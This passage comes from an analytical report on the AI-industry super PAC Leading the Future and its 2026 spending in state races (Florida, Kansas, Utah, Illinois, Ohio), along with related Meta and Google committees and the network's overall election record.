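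Jackson, a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, lost to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner. Jobs and Democracy PAC probably did not spend the roughly $1 million against him that Brown reported. According to Transformer, the rival network filed notice that it would spend the money, then decided not to after complaints from Illinois Democrats and the Congressional Black Caucus. The filing became public on a day when Jackson was attending a memorial for his father. Transformer's Illinois totals include no spending by the rival network, which supports this account.

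Bean won her primary, and LTF counted Illinois among its victories, according to Fox News. But a pro-Israel super PAC had also given her substantial help, so it is hard to tell from her win how much effect LTF's $1.1 million had.

LTF stayed out of another Chicago-area race that more closely resembled the Bores race. State Representative La Shawn Ford, who had supported state bills to regulate AI and cryptocurrency, was running for an open US House seat. The crypto industry's Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against him, but Tech Influence Watch lists no AI super PAC spending there. Ford won the primary.

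### Ohio

Ohio had no well-known frontier safety bill for LTF to fight. In November 2025, the House Technology and Innovation Committee was considering about 15 AI measures, according to State Affairs' *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws* (2025). One would have stopped state agencies and local governments from restricting the use of computing resources, including AI. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Buckeye Institute supported it. A group like LTF might be expected to promote such a bill, but there is no report that LTF did.

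Another bill, HB 469, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025). It would also forbid anyone to marry an AI system or appoint one to manage a company. The committee's chair, Thad Claggett, a Republican from Newark, expected several of the AI bills to leave committee in 2026, but he also expected more changes to them.

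Ohio legislators of both parties opposed preemption, the policy at the center of LTF's campaign. In June 2025, Republican and Democratic members of Claggett's committee wrote to Ohio's two US senators, Bernie Moreno and Jon Husted, asking them to oppose the proposed moratorium on state AI laws (Ohio House's *Rep. Cockley, House Tech & Innovation Committee Urge Ohio Senators to Oppose* (2025)). That November, when US House Republicans considered putting preemption into the annual defense bill, 280 state legislators from around the country signed a letter against it. At least six were from Ohio, and five of those six were Republicans.

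Claggett told State Affairs that he tended to agree with having one national system for some matters, but would not leave Ohioans exposed to criminals using AI while Congress did nothing. Christine Cockley, a Columbus Democrat, pointed to energy and water prices and said Ohioans deserved to have laws made closer to home. LTF would have needed to persuade legislators like Claggett that a federal law would protect people, and the blanket bans then before Congress gave them little reason to think so.

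LTF's known election spending in Ohio supported a Democrat in Congress, Representative Emilia Sykes of Akron. LTF endorsed her in September 2026, and Think Big spent $388,674 on her race. She beat her Republican challenger, Carey Coleman, on November 3. News organizations called the race shortly after the polls closed (Abbott, 2026, *Rep. Emilia Sykes wins reelection to 13th District serving Akron, surrounding areas*), so her win is poor evidence that LTF's money made the difference. Stan reported that LTF spent about $10 million on the general election nationally, mostly on safe seats.

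Super PACs that favor AI safeguards entered Ohio before LTF. By May, they had spent $512,484 supporting Brian Poindexter in the 7th Congressional District, at which point Transformer listed no LTF spending in the state.

LTF's nonprofit, Build American AI, came closer to state policy when it announced a campaign in favor of data centers on August 31. The campaign would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, with ads, research and grassroots organizing. The group told Axios that it had about $50 million on hand and would expand the campaign as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027 (*AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026). It cited Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models and endorsed the Texas governor's policy of making data centers pay their own infrastructure costs.

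This advertising was about policy, and Build American AI said it was focusing for now on issues instead of particular races. It gave no figure for Ohio, so the $388,674 for Sykes could be a small part of what the network spent there.

LTF does not appear in Signal Ohio's account of outside money in the state's 2026 elections, published before the May primary. The super PAC supporting Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, had received $20 million from investor Jeffrey Yass and smaller sums from the sports betting industry. Another group with ties to a betting company had spent about $1 million on Republican primaries for the Ohio House. The account covers only the spring, so it doesn't show what happened between then and November.

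### Meta's and Google's state committees

By August 2026, more than $20 million in AI money had reached state-level races around the country, most of it from Meta and Google, according to Tech Oversight Project figures that Jenkins cites. California, Illinois and Ohio were among the main states for this spending. Neither company appears among LTF's reported donors, but the money is easy to attribute to LTF because news reports call all the groups involved "AI super PACs."

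In California, Google and Meta created California Leads, a $10 million committee for legislative races. Firstenberg's *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide*, a report critical of tech money in California politics, found that the committee had spent more than $1.66 million supporting Andrae Gonzales, a Bakersfield councilman, more than $1.25 million supporting Mark Pulido, and $820,000 supporting David Penaloza. All three were running for the State Assembly. Their campaigns were mostly about housing, jobs and the cost of living.

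California Leads is also separate from Grow California, a committee that Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper launched as a counterweight to organized labor. Eleven of the 12 legislative candidates the two committees supported got through their primaries. Grow California spent more than $2.5 million on ads against Jessie Lopez and Ada Briceño, two labor organizers running for Assembly who had called for AI regulation. Larsen had also backed Bores in New York, so his spending hasn't consistently favored either side of the AI dispute.

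Meta also set up its own committees, with $65 million available for state races. The tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* attributes $45 million to American Tech Excellence and $20 million to META California. It listed both as dormant when LTF had spent $26.3 million, so the $65 million does not represent spending.

Meta's Illinois committee, Making Our Tomorrow, spent more than $560,000 on four candidates for state office, and only one, Paul Kendrick, won. None of the four had led on AI policy. Advocates told Transformer that Meta wanted to influence votes on social media rules and on Pritzker's proposed two-year halt to tax incentives for data centers. Meta was thus spending on the people who would vote on state bills, as LTF had suggested it would itself do in Illinois.

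None of the 18 state legislative candidates that LTF had endorsed by August was from California, Illinois or Ohio. As in New York, federal records wouldn't show any spending through committees that file only with the state, which they do through the secretary of state in California and Ohio and the State Board of Elections in Illinois.

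## Which races for state office did it enter, and who won?

Reporters found that Leading the Future spent money on two races for state office in 2026, both for governor. The group backed Byron Donalds in Florida, who won, and Ty Masterson in Kansas, who lost by less than a percentage point. It also endorsed 18 Republicans for state legislatures, one of whom lost a primary in Utah to the sponsor of an AI bill.

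### Florida

LTF entered the Florida governor's race first. Term limits kept Governor Ron DeSantis from running again, and in February 2026 LTF announced that it would spend $5 million to help Donalds, a Republican congressman endorsed by President Trump, succeed him. LTF's Florida committee, American Mission Florida, registered with the state the same month. Its chairman was Bill Furst, the property appraiser of Sarasota County, and its address was a Staples store in Tallahassee, according to WUSF's *Sarasota's property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026). On March 4, the lead committee gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, which soon spent about $2 million on advertisements for Donalds.

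Only the $2 million paid for anything voters saw. The $5 million was a pledge, and the $3 million was a transfer between two LTF committees. Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026) describes broadcasting records that show about $63,000 going to one Tampa station for a month of 15-second spots, and a similar amount for 30-second ones. LTF did not answer a question about the rest of the pledge. Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (2026) reports that in mid-August the ad tracking firm AdImpact still put LTF's total at just over $2 million. LTF therefore seems to have bought little after the spring. Its ads promoted Trump's endorsement and did not mention AI.

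AI policy was still at stake in the race. DeSantis, unusually for a Republican, wanted stronger AI regulation. He had proposed an "AI Bill of Rights," a set of state protections for consumers, and argued that states had to shield children from AI harms. The bill failed in the legislature in 2026, and neither Jenkins nor Insurance Journal explains why. The bill clashed with Trump's preference for a light national standard, which may have discouraged Republican legislators from supporting it, but no report credits LTF with stopping it. In May DeSantis signed a narrower law that makes large data centers pay for their own energy and water. The next governor would have to decide whether to revive the broader bill.

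Donalds took positions that appealed to both sides of the AI dispute. In private conversations and questionnaires, he endorsed a light federal standard, as LTF wanted. He also supported DeSantis's approach to protecting children. Public First Action, from the rival network, began advertising for him in mid-July and praised him for "standing with Florida and against Washington." By mid-August it too had spent more than $2 million on him. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who helps lead Public First, said Donalds had been "unequivocal" that states should have a role. LTF's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said Donalds understood the need to embrace "American innovation." Both men may have described his statements accurately, but their groups wanted different policies from him as governor.

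Donalds moved toward the critics of data centers. He had said that "Florida should lead" on AI, but by July he was telling developers in an ad that unless they protected Floridians' pocketbooks, "you won't build data centers, period." On July 20 he announced a bill in Congress that would require data centers to get their electricity and water from private sources. Brown (2026) noted in *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water* that this was a striking proposal from a candidate with support from pro-AI committees. It was not necessarily a defeat for LTF, because Donalds said developers were "more than willing" to pay, and LTF's own nonprofit endorsed a similar policy in Texas a few weeks later. His opponents went further. James Fishback, a rival in the Republican primary, campaigned against data centers, and the leading Democrat, David Jolly, called for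 a moratorium on building them.

Donalds won the August 18 primary and beat Jolly on November 3. He led 50.1 percent to 48.7 percent when the Associated Press called the race (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*). Trump had carried the state by 13 points two years earlier. LTF's ads probably made little difference to the nomination, since Donalds had a large polling lead and had raised $22 million by the end of March. The general election was close enough for money to matter, but most of LTF's known advertising had run months before.

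### Kansas

By mid-August LTF had also spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, the president of the Kansas Senate, as Jenkins reported. Masterson won the Republican primary for governor early that month but lost in November to Cindy Holscher, a Democratic state senator who had promised to halt new data centers. The Associated Press took nine days to call the race. Holscher led by a little more than 7,000 votes, 50.3 percent to 49.7 percent, according to Inquisitr's *Cindy Holscher defeats Ty Masterson for Kansas governor, AP projects* (2026).

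Forecasters had considered Kansas the most likely of the year's 36 governor's races to flip from Democratic to Republican, and LTF's nonprofit had picked the state as one of the first three for its campaign in favor of data centers. *Democrat Cindy Holscher is elected Kansas' next governor* (Hanna, 2026) described her win as part of a national wave of Democratic victories. That wave could easily account for her 7,000-vote margin, so the result doesn't prove that voters punished Masterson over data centers or AI money.

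LTF's loss in Kansas was only partial. Masterson kept his seat and remains the Senate's top Republican leader, and his party controls both chambers, according to Salina Post's *Read Ty Masterson's statement after loss in race for Kansas governor* (2026). He will therefore have a large say in whether any AI bill gets a vote.

### The state legislative candidates

LTF announced its first endorsements in state legislative races on April 23. The Hill's *Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative races* (2026) lists the 18 candidates, none of them from the four launch states.

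| State | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Rep. Justin Wilmeth |
| Florida | House Speaker Daniel Perez; Reps. Sam Garrison and Fiona McFarland |
| Georgia | Sens. John Albers and Shawn Still |
| Michigan | House Speaker Matt Hall; Reps. Parker Fairbairn, Rylee Linting and Bill G. Schuette |
| Mississippi | Rep. Jill Ford; Sen. Bart Williams |
| Pennsylvania | Rep. Alec Ryncavage; Sens. Tracy Pennycuick and Greg Rothman |
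| Texas | Rep. Trent Ashby, running for state Senate; Brett Ligon |
| Utah | Sen. Daniel McCay |

The two speakers are the most interesting candidates because a speaker can often keep a bill from reaching a vote. Endorsing one costs almost nothing and may earn some goodwill.

There is no sign that the group spent much on the 18 legislative candidates. Jenkins, writing in August, gave sums for the two governor's races but none for the legislative candidates. No news outlet seems to have counted how many of the group's candidates won, but at least one, McCay, lost.

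LTF also told The Hill that it would endorse Democratic state legislators "soon." Four months later, Jenkins still counted only the 18 Republicans, and there is no sign that LTF later released a Democratic list. LTF supported both parties in congressional races, but every candidate for state office reporters have linked to it was a Republican.

LTF's leaders gave different accounts of what they wanted from the states. Zac Moffatt said in April that "states play a critical role in getting this right." In July, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Josh Vlasto denied that LTF was against state laws and pointed to its support for the final version of New York's RAISE Act. LTF had opposed Alex Bores largely because he pushed for the stronger version. In August, Hunt told Jenkins that AI policy belonged at the federal level because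 it was "very difficult" to balance protection and innovation "in piecemeal fashion."

These statements are compatible if LTF would tolerate modest state laws until Congress acts and wants friendly legislators to keep those laws modest. In that case, though, a legislator who passed no AI law might serve its purposes just as well.

### Utah

McCay's opponent was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google. Deseret News (2026) reported that Fiefia announced his run for McCay's seat, in Senate District 18, on December 31, 2025. LTF endorsed McCay almost four months later, opposing one of the best-known Republican sponsors of AI regulation in any state.

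Fiefia's AI transparency bill, which would have required companies to have child safety protocols, was an early target of the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws. The White House pressed him to drop it, and the administration helped block it, according to Riccardi (2026) in *Election 2026 Artificial Intelligence*. Fiefia brought the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt to the state Capitol to argue for the bill, but it did not pass.

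The race between McCay and Fiefia came closest to the state campaigns LTF had described at its launch. Like Bores, Fiefia had sponsored an AI bill and was seeking higher office, but the seat he sought would let him introduce the bill again. LTF doesn't appear to have spent anything to stop him. In June, Deseret News reported that Think Big had spent $450,000 in Utah, all of it to support Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for Congress. That support later grew to about $1.1 million. On primary day, Deseret News described the contest between McCay and Fiefia without mentioning LTF. LTF's only known support for McCay is the inclusion of his name on a list, though Utah's own records might show more.

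Fiefia nearly won the nomination outright at the state party convention in April, taking almost 59 percent of the delegates, according to KSL's *2 sitting GOP lawmakers battle each other in Utah Senate primary*. He then won the June 23 primary. He is on the November ballot against a Democrat, A. Dane Anderson, according to Utah's official list, *2026 candidate filings*. Axios wrote prematurely that he had "won election to the Utah state Senate."

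McCay had several problems besides AI. He blamed his loss on high prices, general anger at incumbents, and a bill he had sponsored that gave about $1 billion in subsidies to bring professional hockey to downtown Salt Lake City, well outside his district. A lobbyist quoted in the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) said McCay had also lost some conservatives by pushing to change the state flag. Two other prominent Republican legislators lost the same night, including Senate President Stuart Adams, who had helped advance an unpopular data center.

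McCay and Fiefia did not differ sharply on data centers. Fiefia supported them where they brought "a true net benefit," and McCay doubted that taxpayers should subsidize them. But Fiefia made AI part of his campaign. He attacked AI super PAC money and said that protecting children online was among the subjects voters raised most. He won the Republican primary despite a public fight with the White House over AI, though his win doesn't prove that supporting AI regulation wins elections.

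### The state share of LTF's spending

LTF spent $2.8 million on races for state office ($2.0 million on the Florida advertisements and $0.8 million in Kansas). Its federal committees separately reported $37.6 million in independent expenditures, so the state races accounted for 6.9 percent of the combined $40.4 million.

The share rises if the larger Florida figures replace the cost of the ads:

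| Figure used for Florida | State-office total, with Kansas | All election spending | State share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements, $2.0 million | $2.8 million | $40.4 million | 6.9% |
| Transfer, $3.0 million | $3.8 million | $41.4 million | 9.2% |
| Pledge, $5.0 million | $5.8 million | $43.4 million | 13.4% |

The advertising figure is the best measure of what LTF did, although it stops in August and would miss anything American Mission Florida bought in the fall. Even if LTF kept its whole pledge to Donalds, races for state office got less than one dollar in seven. Think Big spent nearly three times as much against Bores as LTF is known to have spent on both governor's races. None of these totals include Build American AI.

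### The network's overall record

According to CNBC, LTF had backed 28 candidates in congressional primaries by the end of June. Of these, 25 had won, two were still waiting for their primaries, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost. Bores, whom LTF opposed, also lost.

LTF did worse in November. Its largest expense after the Bores race was supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. It spent $5.2 million on her according to Citation Needed, or $4.8 million according to Stan. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." In North Carolina, LTF spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary, but she then lost to Representative Don Davis (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). Including the $1.4 million for Jackson, LTF spent at least $7.1 million, or 19 percent of its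 federal total, on candidates who lost.

A group can raise its win rate by backing candidates in safe seats, without changing who sits in Congress. If it supports 20 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning, it should expect 19 victories even if its ads persuade nobody. Fairshake's spokesman cited victories in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

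LTF's roughly $10 million in general election spending also went mostly to safe seats. Sledge found that only 5 percent of all the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

Safe seats may still be worth the money to LTF. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Insurance Journal that big PACs give to likely winners because they want access to them. Fairshake's experience lends this some support, since a major stablecoin bill became law after its 2024 campaign. If LTF is buying access, the bills and votes of the next Congress will be a better measure of its success than its win rate.

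The defeats are also hard to interpret. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost, so Graham might have lost even if no AI money had been spent. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn spending into victories. Public First went further and called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but it is LTF's rival and had lost its own most expensive race, in which it backed Bores. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. On election night voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which suggests that a few more ads for friendly incumbents would not have fixed the industry's problem with the public.

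LTF finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan. That would pay for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores. Citation Needed lists LTF's remaining cash as zero, which seems inconsistent with the roughly $76 million it raised and the $37.6 million its committees reported spending on candidates.
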